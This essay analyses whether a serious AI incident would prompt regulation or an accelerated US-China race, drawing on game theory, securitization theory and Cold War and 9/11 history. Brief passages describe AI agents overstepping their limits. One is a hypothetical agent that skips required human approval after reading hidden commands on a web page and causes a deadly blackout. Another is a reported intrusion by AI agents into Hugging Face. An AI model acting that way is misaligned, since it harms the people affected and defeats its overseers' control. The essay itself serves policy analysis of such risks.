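# Whether an AI crisis would bring regulation or a faster race with China

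## The two predictions and the ideas behind them

An AI crisis is an incident involving artificial intelligence (AI) that is serious and public enough to put new government action on the agenda. It could be an accident, such as an AI system shutting down part of a power grid while doing another job, or an attack in which criminals or a foreign state use AI. People who work on AI safety often call such an event a warning shot if humanity survives it. Governments could respond with regulation, meaning legally binding rules for those who build or deploy AI. They could also respond with acceleration, meaning action to speed up AI development or deployment, or the removal of rules that slow it.

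Some writers expect a visible AI disaster to lead to binding rules on developers, and others expect it to speed up the race between the United States and China. Their rivalry makes it hard to guess which would happen. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches capable humans at most mental work. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both statements as signs that the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States, though they judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

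### A disaster that wins binding rules

Governments often wait until harm has happened before they act. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight may become discussable only after a concrete incident. Politicians would find it easier to respond to a failure that everyone had seen than to trust a prediction. Some AI executives have also made their support conditional on evidence. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that much stronger action "will depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would jolt world leaders into acting, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in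 AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*.

The fullest argument for this prediction appears in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It responds to the common pessimistic view that governments would shrug off an AI disaster, since they did little to prevent the next pandemic after COVID-19 killed millions. The essay argues that most people see a pandemic as a natural event, which leaves their anger without an obvious target, whereas they could blame a disaster at an AI laboratory on a specific company, quite possibly one that many people already dislike. Its precedent is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted down in 1979. The accident did not conclusively kill anyone, yet by this account activists used it to win rules so costly that new American reactors stopped making economic sense. For AI, the essay predicts something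 between the approvals that drug companies must obtain and the hurdles that a nuclear start-up would face.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. American utilities had already cut their orders for new reactors to a handful a year by the mid-1970s, so the accident can't fully explain the decline. One reader replied that the rules on civil reactors left military nuclear work almost untouched, and that an AI law might likewise keep advanced chips from the public while the big laboratories carried on. Another noted that the United States could prevent meltdowns at home through its own regulation, whatever other countries did. This difference matters most under rivalry, since nobody feared that another country's power stations would defeat a nation that stopped building its own. The essayist's second comparison also fits the title poorly. It likens the long-term response to the one after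 September 11, with new agencies, bigger intelligence budgets and "a war in the wrong country". That is a forecast of a stronger security state, which might or might not restrain AI.

### A disaster that feeds the race

The most rigorous argument for the opposite prediction comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theoretic model of two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. Tan, a finance scholar, takes the United States and China as the real-world pair. A successful AGI is worth V. It works safely with probability π, which rises as safety research proceeds, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. Whoever deploys first pays an investment I, and the rival receives a share S of the prize. The payoffs are:

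- going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player stops waiting once going first is as good as going second. Setting the two payoffs equal cancels the catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, because both players suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), each player deploys as soon as V reaches I/π, however large D is.

Suppose, as an invented example, that I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. Each player will deploy once V reaches 12.5, although going first has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". Now suppose that a frightening incident teaches both governments that a catastrophe would cost 200. Going first then has a positive expected value only when V is above 62.5, but each player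 still deploys once V reaches 12.5. Tan concludes that warning shots will fail to deter the race, because the winner's prize remains intact.

How far this applies to real governments depends on the second payoff's assumption that a player who holds back will see the rival deploy. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before a race has begun, found a stable outcome of mutual restraint when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. An incident could also change more than D. If it convinced both sides that π was 0.5 and not 0.8, the trigger in the example would rise from 12.5 to 20. That would be a real delay, though 20 is still far below the 120 at which going first would then be worthwhile. Tan's own remedies include a kind of regulation, in which a developer would post capital in advance and forfeit it on releasing an uncertified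 system. This cost falls only on the first mover, so it does not cancel out. But a government that imposed it only on its own firms would raise their trigger and not the rival's.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, start from the same rivalry but give the opposite advice. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a lead of nine and a half miles has reason to run. Two runners who start level would do better to call off the race, since each is as likely to lose as to win. They conclude that if China has caught up, the United States should race less. Their argument is about what two self-interested governments should do when each can check on the other, and frightened leaders in the week after a disaster may not reason that way.

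A crisis could also speed up AI development for reasons that don't depend on game theory. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could argue that a smarter model would not have been fooled. Yudkowsky and Soares think a weak response is just as possible. After COVID-19, governments did not ban the small field of research that makes viruses more dangerous, though whether the virus leaked from a laboratory is still disputed.

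### Measures that fall on the foreigner

Both predictions treat AI developers as one group that a government either restrains or spurs on. But a government could restrain foreign developers while leaving its own alone or helping them. The closest thing to a published forecast of this outcome is in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that tests imagined disasters against a list of conditions for an effective response. It argues that if a hostile state used AI to attack critical infrastructure, the attack would probably be part of a wider crisis, and "that external rival will absorb the backlash rather than the enabling technology".

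Ordinary politics already shows a mild form of this pattern. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, Amodei cited it as a reason to cut China's access to advanced chips further, as Goldstein and Salib note. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI race* describes how industry and national security figures use the race argument, the claim that rules on US developers would hand the lead to China, to resist antitrust and privacy rules on large American technology companies. State support for AI development has grown at the same time. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* contains an early warning that regulation would become harder to pass once "China hawks" equated slowing AI with losing. None of this evidence comes from the aftermath of a disaster, so it shows that the race argument is already in use but not whether it would remain persuasive after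 a few hundred deaths.

### Securitization theory

The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a warning to one person and a small bug that engineers can patch to another, so somebody has to persuade others of what it means. *Warning shots*, an essay that favours caution, also worries about which direction the response will take, since it "depends on the framing, the politics, and the fear".

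*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the international relations theory of securitization. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The securitizing actor is whoever makes the claim, often a president, a minister or the head of an agency. The referent object is what the actor says is in danger and must survive, such as the nation or humanity. The claim is called a securitizing move, and the issue is securitized only once the audience accepts it. An emergency measure is a step that the audience would reject in ordinary times, such as secrecy, rule by decree or the suspension of a right.

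Buzan and his co-authors treat the move as a speech act, an utterance that does something by being spoken, as a promise does. They ask who succeeds in getting something treated as a threat, not whether the threat is real, and they generally regard success as a failure of ordinary politics. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, applies the idea to American warnings about Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware. Washington tries to turn a commercial relationship into a matter of survival, and the attempt works only if Europeans accept it despite their own good experience with the products. Other researchers have searched AI policy texts for the same kind of move.

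The response to an AI crisis depends heavily on the referent object, the thing said to be under threat. Suppose an American company's AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, maintains software for electricity distributors in three states. One January night it installs an update that cuts power to two million people for four days, and sixty of them die. The logs show that the agent failed to ask a human for approval when it should have, and that it had just read a web page containing hidden commands, hosted on a server rented by a firm in Shenzhen. Intelligence agencies suspect the Chinese state, with low confidence.

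| | "AI is the threat" | "China is the threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely actor | Safety researchers, senators from the three states | The president's security advisers, the company itself |
| Referent object | Humanity | The nation |
| The move | A machine ignored its operators, and a stronger one could do this everywhere | A hostile state turned American technology on American homes |
| Natural measures | A halt on training stronger models, licences, inspection, a treaty | Sanctions, a ban on Chinese models, tighter chip controls, faster military AI |
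| Whom they bind | Every developer, American and Chinese | Chinese firms, while American ones gain contracts and waivers |

If the crisis is seen as a danger to humanity, the Chinese are in danger too, and Beijing becomes a necessary partner. That makes it hard to act quickly, because a halt that bound only American firms would not seem to address the threat. If the crisis is seen as a danger to the nation, regulating the American company looks like punishing the victim, and the skipped approval is forgotten. Neither view fully determines the policy, though. A president who feared China could still regulate American laboratories by ordering them to vet their staff and secure their models, and one who feared AI could still fund more of it as a defence. Congress could also respond to a disaster without treating it as an emergency, by passing a licensing act through its ordinary committees,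 and securitization theory would do little to explain that.

Critics say the theory is vague about who the audience is. In Max's European case, it includes at least firms, publics and policymakers. In 2005, Thierry Balzacq distinguished the moral support that leaders want from the public from the formal support they need from a body that can authorise the measure. Paul Roe applied this distinction in 2008 to Britain's decision to invade Iraq. On his account, many Britons accepted that Iraq was a threat but still opposed the war, and Parliament's vote was enough for the government to proceed. In the blackout case, Congress would have to pass any new statute, but a president who relied on existing emergency powers might need to persuade very few people.

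The theory is also unclear about when a move has succeeded. In one passage of the 1998 book, a move succeeds if the claim gains enough of a hearing that leaders could use it to justify emergency measures. In another, emergency action is itself one of the components of success. Suppose most Americans came to blame China for the blackout and Congress then did nothing. The move would have succeeded by the first test but failed by the second, so public beliefs and the government's response should be recorded separately.

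The rally effect is a rise, usually short, in public support for a leader after a sudden international crisis. It can temporarily make the public more willing to listen to a president. Because it follows international crises, it should favour the claim about China over the claim about AI.

### Five questions for comparing cases

Five questions can be used to compare a Soviet satellite launch in 1957 with the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

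The prediction of regulation assumes that people will blame a domestic company for the crisis, while the prediction of a faster race assumes that they will blame a hostile state. People can also blame those more directly involved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that anger over armed police robots would fall on the police departments and the manufacturers, and that the AI developers further upstream would escape it.

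Attribution is the public judgement of who caused an incident, with a stated degree of confidence. It can affect politics even when it is wrong, and it can also come too late to have much effect. A reader of the LessWrong essay imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. Some experts blame an AI that broke into the control systems, while others blame human hackers or thieves. A year later, the case against the AI is fairly convincing, but the explosion is no longer news.

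The response to a crisis may depend on who already has a remedy ready. Yudkowsky and Soares point to September 11, after which the United States also overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because officials who already wanted to do so now had an opportunity. An AI crisis could similarly help pass a licensing bill that had already been drafted, or bring sanctions against Chinese firms that officials had already listed.

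A measure might bind foreign firms, domestic developers or both, and a voluntary pledge legally binds nobody. The text of a measure does not always show whom it will bind, since rules written against foreign AI can come to bind domestic developers too, an effect known as spillover.

A measure still in force several years after a crisis is better evidence of a change in policy than one that passed in the first month, since a rally is usually short. Legislators may later repeal laws, courts may strike down orders, and agencies may stop enforcing rules that remain on the books.

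## Sputnik, the missile gap and the test ban treaty, 1957–1963

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Less than six weeks earlier it had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and the same type of rocket launched Sputnik. The launch hurt nobody, and the Soviet government announced it, so there was no doubt about who was responsible. Americans argued about who had let the Soviet Union get there first, and Democrats and much of the press blamed the Republican president, Dwight Eisenhower. By the end of 1958 the United States had a new military research agency, a civilian space agency and a large programme of federal aid to education. In 1962 the two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba, and in 1963 they signed a treaty that banned nuclear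 tests everywhere except underground.

### How frightened the public was

Surveys from the time suggest that Americans reacted to Sputnik more calmly than the many accounts of a national panic in 1957 describe. Commentators still use the phrase "Sputnik moment", as they did in 2025 when DeepSeek released its strong AI model. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, reviewed the surveys in October 1958 at a meeting recorded in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. After it, Gallup found that only about half were surprised. In a Minnesota poll, 65 per cent thought the United States could launch its own satellite within thirty days, though it took almost four months. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 per cent thought the country had fallen dangerously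 behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level.

Michael concluded that if the launch had traumatised anyone, it was people in Washington. Officials judged the public mood by the newspapers, and many officials and commentators used the launch to press grievances they already had. Gallup's figures on the fear of war also suggest that the public was not traumatised. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, Smith (2003) reports that 35 per cent of Americans expected a world war within five years in April 1957, 34 per cent in November, a month after Sputnik, and 24 per cent in April 1958.

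Other evidence suggests more alarm. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* describes an uproar that took several days to build, as commentators worked out what the satellite meant for national security. *Life* magazine printed "The Case for Being Panicky". According to the history magazine American Heritage, readers were persuaded. It cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-distance rockets. On 3 November a second, much heavier Sputnik carried a dog into orbit, which made the Soviet claim to have a working ICBM more believable. On 7 November Eisenhower told his advisers he had just been told that fear had spread throughout the population.

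These findings conflict less than their descriptions suggest. In the Opinion Research Corporation's poll, 49 per cent thought that the United States was behind, almost the same share as in the Gallup poll that *American Heritage* cites as a sign of fear. But most of those people also expected the country to catch up, and people could think it was behind without being afraid. Most people learned what Sputnik meant from the press and politicians, so the polls can't show how the public would have felt if those sources had kept quiet.

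Eisenhower tried to calm the alarm at his first press conference after the launch, on 9 October, saying that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", as American Heritage recounts. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had supplied the argument that the satellite had doubtful value and that an American one was already on schedule. This did not reassure the press. Eight days later, a preliminary study by the United States Information Agency, *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), found that allied governments were worried about the military balance and that the agitation in America had added to their worry. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* argues that the outcry in American newspapers persuaded the Soviet leadership to go ahead with the second Sputnik. The outcry also pushed Eisenhower into backing a second satellite project,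 Explorer, in case the first, Vanguard, failed. On 6 December, the Vanguard rocket rose a few feet and exploded.

### The Gaither report

Eisenhower already had a study under way that would make it harder to stay calm. In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the National Security Council had asked for advice on fallout shelters and other ways to protect civilians, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the study. H. Rowan Gaither, chairman of the Ford Foundation, led the panel until illness made him step back in September. More than ninety people worked on the study, and they soon went beyond shelters. They thought the best protection for American cities was a bomber force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back.

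The Security Resources Panel (1957) delivered its findings on 7 November, four days after the launch of the second Sputnik. It recommended raising the first deployment of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and that of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240. Strengthening the deterrent would cost $19 billion over five years, and shelters and air defences for the population another $25 billion, on top of a defence budget of $38 billion a year. The panel thought the measures urgent because it forecast that Soviet ICBMs might leave the American bomber force almost completely exposed by 1959.

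Eisenhower was sceptical. When panel members briefed him on 4 November, he said that democracies could apparently do such things only in a crisis, and that "we do not think government by crisis is the right process". The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) also records his worry about how to keep up public support "without hysteria". He rejected proposals for a Manhattan Project for missiles, much like the one that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed to Congress for AGI in 2024. His advisers had told him that missile work was so deeply rooted in the separate armed services that moving it would slow it down. He pointed out that serious work on ballistic missiles had begun in 1954 and 1955.

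The full council heard the panel three days later. Eisenhower said that the country must neither panic nor grow complacent, and that Sputnik had perhaps been helpful in this. Dulles objected that if Americans built shelters and the British and French could not, the United States could write off its European allies. He also thought that heavy military spending would leave too little money for the economic contest with Moscow. Eisenhower remarked that if they were all in the Kremlin, they would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) shows that the council adopted nothing that day. The council sent the recommendations to departments for comment, and in January 1958 it asked for further reports over the year.

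At the end of the meeting, Eisenhower said it would be interesting to see how long the document's contents stayed secret. *The Washington Post* published most of the recommendations in December, but the text stayed classified until January 1973, when *The New York Times* won its release on appeal. For fifteen years, politicians could therefore cite a frightening document that voters could not check.

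### The laws of 1958

Congress and the administration moved faster on three other measures, each building on something that existed or that people had wanted before Sputnik.

| Measure | Date | Money | Before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), for military research | 7 February 1958 | First appropriation of about $520 million | Long-standing complaints about rivalry between the armed services |
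| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Act signed 29 July, agency opened 1 October 1958 | Took over a body with 8,000 staff and about $100 million a year | That body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, dated from 1915 |
| National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | About $1 billion over four years | Student-aid bills that had failed in Congress |

ARPA was the newest of the three. On 4 November 1957 John McCloy, a banker on the Gaither panel, told Eisenhower that people thought bickering between the armed services was hurting the country. Eisenhower replied that Neil McElroy, his secretary of defence, was preparing to put all future missile development under a single director. He added that McElroy, having just taken office, could make such changes without blaming anyone. The missile programme did not depend on Sputnik. In 1955 a panel under James Killian,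 who became Eisenhower's science adviser in November 1957, had already urged the National Security Council to give the ICBM the highest national priority, in a passage that the Air Force Historical Foundation reproduces.

The education act is the clearest example of a crisis helping to pass an old proposal. Two Alabama Democrats, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had wanted federal money for students before 1957, but earlier bills had failed because of disputes over racial segregation, church schools and federal control. Stewart McClure, the clerk of Hill's committee, later recalled urging the senator to present education as a matter of defence, and the word became part of the act's title. The act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

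Having a remedy ready was not enough to get it adopted. A presidential panel had backed the shelter programme and put a price on it, but Congress never funded one on anything like the proposed scale. ARPA, NASA and the education act cost far less, and each gave somebody money without asking anyone to build a shelter.

All three measures accelerated the race, and none restrained anyone who built rockets. The only people who took on a new duty were students who borrowed under the education act. Until Congress dropped the requirement in 1962, they had to sign a statement that they did not support any organisation that sought to overthrow the government. NASA and ARPA, now called DARPA, still exist.

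### The missile gap

Sputnik left a longer-lasting belief that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, more ICBMs than the United States. American officials could not see Soviet missile sites clearly, so they had to forecast the number of missiles. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints a once-secret history of these forecasts, written by two officers of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The table gives the intelligence agencies' joint forecast from the winter of 1959–60, the Air Force's own figures, and the number of launchers that analysts later established.

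| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

American analysts had evidence that the Soviet Union was testing its first ICBM and assumed it would deploy the missile in large numbers. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build very few, partly because the rocket was so unwieldy that it needed a huge base. In early 1960 an inter-agency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. CIA officers reasoned that a large programme would need up to half a million construction workers and that someone should have noticed them. The Air Force concluded instead that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

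Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistaken American belief in a missile gap by claiming in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. At the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's public discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said Soviet records show that the leadership feared an American attack and was bluffing to hide its weakness. John Prados, another historian on the panel, added that Khrushchev had a spy with access to the American estimates, so he could learn how well the bluff was working. The journalist Fred Kaplan pointed out that in 1956 analysts had expected 500 Soviet bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, officials decided that Moscow must be building 500 missiles instead.

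Satellite photographs settled whether there was a missile gap. The first successful mission of the secret Corona programme, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union. The joint estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers fell to between 50 and 100 in June 1961, then to between 10 and 25 in September, after photographs had ruled out most of the suspected sites. Meanwhile, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, had told his Western handlers that Khrushchev's claims were a bluff. By September the United States had more ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union, and Bird and Bird think this had probably been true since 1959.

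Many people had gained from the claim of a missile gap. Air Force officers could use it to argue for more bombers and missiles, and Bird and Bird note that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit. Army and Navy intelligence, whose budgets did not depend on matching Soviet ICBMs, expected only about 50 by mid-1961. Even that was more than ten times the real number, so self-interest explains only part of the error. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, credits CIA analysts with arguing for no more than a dozen. But in the estimates that Bird and Bird print, the CIA's own 1960 forecast was higher than the Army's and Navy's, though lower than the Air Force's.

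Democrats gained politically from the missile gap, above all John F. Kennedy, who used it in his campaigns for the Senate in 1958 and the presidency in 1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* judges that he consistently misdescribed the trend. Day rejects the popular excuse that nobody told Kennedy the truth before he took office. Naftali is more forgiving, and asks how any president could safely have called a rival's bluff over Berlin without hard numbers. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had blamed the myth on patriotic but emotional people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy later joked on a secret recording that he was among those who had spread it.

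McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the new administration still sped up missile production that spring. By 1967 the United States had 656 missiles on submarines and 1,054 ICBMs, far more than the 600 that had seemed bold in 1957. Correcting the estimate was not enough to stop weapons programmes that already had contractors, bases and a place in the budget.

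The strategist Wohlstetter (1974), objecting to this account, pointed out that American analysts later underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than the roughly three years of the missile gap. The 1959 forecasts were still too high, but his point is a fair warning against assuming that intelligence agencies always exaggerate. He also calculated that American spending on strategic forces fell steeply from its 1956–1961 level. Spending could fall while missile numbers grew because missiles replaced a large and expensive bomber force.

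### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and this time the photographs left little room for argument about whose they were. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October and ordered a naval blockade. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade the island, and Kennedy privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

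During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's letters took many hours to reach Kennedy, and on the last day Khrushchev had his answer read out on Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between their capitals, which opened on 30 August. It cost little and did not limit either country's weapons.

Efforts to ban nuclear tests began years before the Cuban crisis. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, and foreign leaders and American scientists began calling for a halt to testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and soon stopped testing by informal agreement. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed within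 weeks. The main obstacle to a complete ban was inspection, since underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. On 27 August 1962, two months before the Cuban crisis, Britain and the United States offered Moscow a choice between a complete ban with inspections and a partial one without them.

After Cuba the negotiators sought a complete ban. Khrushchev offered up to three inspections a year, the Americans came down from eight or more to seven, and the talks stalled. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced new talks in Moscow. The negotiators settled for a partial ban and finished in less than two weeks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on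 10 October.

Public fear did little to bring about the treaty. Smith disputes the usual accounts of near-panic in October 1962. Of 547 people interviewed in two Illinois communities during and just after the most dangerous days, 45 per cent thought the crisis had made war less likely, and 28 per cent thought it had made war more likely. Only about one in nine had done anything differently because of Cuba. The share of Americans who expected a world war within five years fell from 53 per cent in September 1961 to 24 per cent in April 1963. Optimism about relations with Moscow was fading too. The share who thought a peaceful settlement possible fell from 61 per cent in December 1962 to 44 per cent in August 1963, days after the signing.

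Kennedy could not rely on a rally effect either. His approval rose from 61 per cent in mid-October 1962 to 76 per cent in December, after the Cuban missile crisis, but was back at 61 per cent by June 1963. Gallup had found a majority for a mutual halt to testing as early as 1957, and polls in the summer of 1963 showed clear majorities for ratifying the test ban treaty. Yet the early mail to Congress ran heavily against it. Raymond Bauer, who spoke alongside Michael at the 1958 seminar, had described the same mismatch in the trade debates of 1953 to 1955, when most people told pollsters they favoured lower barriers but 90 per cent of letters to Congress demanded protection. Kennedy had ordered the blockade of Cuba without a vote, but the treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and his side organised its own campaign for it.

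The treaty bound the governments that made the weapons, including the American one. It has lasted, and more than a hundred countries joined. But France and China refused, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing. Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, all underground, and their arsenals continued to grow. The clearest gain was in public health, because the largest sources of fallout stopped.

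### Whether the near-disaster explains the restraint

One simple explanation of these six years is that a rival's success sets off a race, while a disaster that both sides narrowly escape makes them cautious. This explanation has some merit. After Sputnik, Americans feared for their nation, and the natural response was to try to overtake the Soviet Union. Likewise, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon. The Cuban missile crisis changed what people feared. Kennedy had already warned in his blockade speech that in a nuclear war "the fruits of victory would be ashes in our mouth", and after the crisis he could present war itself as the enemy. He and Khrushchev had both seen how easily they could lose control of events.

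The dates fit this account less well. The test ban talks and the informal halt to testing began in 1958, one year after Sputnik and in the middle of the missile scare. Eisenhower accepted the halt although many Americans thought the United States was behind the Soviet Union, perhaps because he did not think so himself. The partial ban that became law had been proposed before the United States discovered the missiles in Cuba. So the crisis strengthened support for an existing proposal, much as Sputnik had done for student aid.

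Smith concludes that Americans saw the Cuban missile crisis as a victory for the United States rather than a shared disaster. In December 1962 a plurality of 45 per cent expected Soviet power to decline in the coming year, the only such result between 1960 and 1980. Soviet officials had reason to see the crisis as a defeat. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet diplomat who worked out the details of the withdrawal with McCloy, reportedly warned him that the Americans would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs fast enough to draw level with the United States by the end of the decade. The crisis thus encouraged one measure of restraint but also a larger arms build-up.

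Satellites had also confirmed by then that the United States was ahead, which strengthened Kennedy's position in the negotiations. In 1960, a candidate who proposed to stop testing could have been accused of locking in an American disadvantage. By 1963 that charge was weaker, and a halt suited the side with the lead. Two shocks are too few to show how much of the restraint came from fear and how much from confidence in that lead.

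The test ban treaty worked because it barely affected what the two sides were competing for. Both could keep improving their warheads underground while they stopped spreading fallout through the air. The treaty also needed no inspectors, because instruments outside a country's borders could detect an explosion in the atmosphere. A ban on underground tests would have required Khrushchev to let foreigners onto Soviet territory more often than he was willing to. Tan's model of the AI race predicts that fear of a catastrophe will not stop two rivals while there is still a prize for winning, and the arms build-up after 1963 looks much like that.

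## The September 11 attacks, 2001

On 11 September 2001 nineteen men hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers fought back. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, whereas Sputnik had killed nobody and the Cuban missile crisis had ended without a war. Millions watched the attacks on live television. Within days American officials blamed al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network, and later investigations confirmed this. Within ten weeks Congress had widened the government's surveillance powers and taken airport security away from the airlines. Eighteen months after the attacks the United States invaded Iraq, which had played no part in them.

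### A record rally

President George W. Bush's approval rating rose further and stayed high for longer than any other rally that Gallup had measured.

| Gallup poll | Approve of Bush |
|---|---|
| 7–10 September 2001, just before the attacks | 51% |
| 14–15 September 2001 | 86% |
| 21–22 September 2001, after his address to Congress | 90% |
| 5–8 September 2002 | 66% |
| March 2003, before the invasion of Iraq | 58% |
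| March 2003, after the invasion began | 71% |
| Late September 2003 | 50% |

Bush's approval rating stayed above 80 per cent for almost six months and above 70 per cent for ten, according to Gallup's *Despite Recent Lows, Bush Approval Average Midrange*. It took just over two years to return to its level before the attacks. No earlier president's rally in approval had lasted more than 46 weeks, a Republican pollster told the Los Angeles Times for *Bush Falls to Pre-9/11 Approval Rating* (2003).

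Most of the new support came from Bush's opponents, since nearly all Republicans already approved of him. Hetherington and Nelson (2003), in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, compared Gallup's figures for August and late September 2001. Approval rose from 28 to 84 per cent among Democrats, from 53 to 91 per cent among independents and from 89 to 98 per cent among Republicans. By October 2002 it had fallen to 45 per cent among Democrats but was still 95 per cent among Republicans.

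Other rallies were much smaller. *Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect* (Moore, 2001) lists sixteen rallies since 1941 in which a president's approval rose by at least ten points. Apart from September 11, the largest was 18 points, at the start of the Gulf War in 1991. Pearl Harbor added only 12 points to Franklin Roosevelt's rating, partly because 72 per cent of Americans already approved of him.

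This list leaves out crises that barely moved opinion. William Baker and John Oneal avoided that problem in a 2001 study that covered US military disputes from 1933 to 1992, whether or not a rally followed. They found that the typical dispute did little for the president's approval. Approval rose more when a dispute made the front page, when the White House spoke about it prominently and when both parties supported the president. An AI incident that officials mention once and newspapers barely cover would probably produce no rally, even if a foreign state had caused it.

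### Why people rally

The political scientist John Mueller gave the first systematic account of rallies in 1970, using Gallup ratings of presidents from Truman to Johnson. To count as a rally event, he thought, an event had to be international, to involve the United States and particularly the president directly, and to be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". His list of these events included Sputnik, although no gain for Eisenhower in 1957 was large enough for Moore's list.

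Mueller attributed rallies to patriotism, arguing that in a crisis the president stands for the nation, so people who dislike his policies still support him. Richard Brody objected in 1991 that patriotism could not explain why some crises produced a rally and others didn't. He argued that the public rallies when opposition leaders fall silent or offer cautious support, because the news then contains little criticism of the president.

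Hetherington and Nelson think patriotism explains how a rally starts and the behaviour of opposition leaders explains how long it lasts. They argue that Brody's explanation of how rallies start may be circular, since politicians often withhold criticism because the public has already rallied. In 1979 John Connally, a Republican candidate for president, criticised President Carter the day after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran. The public reaction was so hostile that he reversed himself and called for unity. In 2002 leading Democrats criticised Bush over the economy and corporate scandals but mostly supported his war on terrorism. By Hetherington and Nelson's account, this support kept his approval rating well above its level before the attacks.

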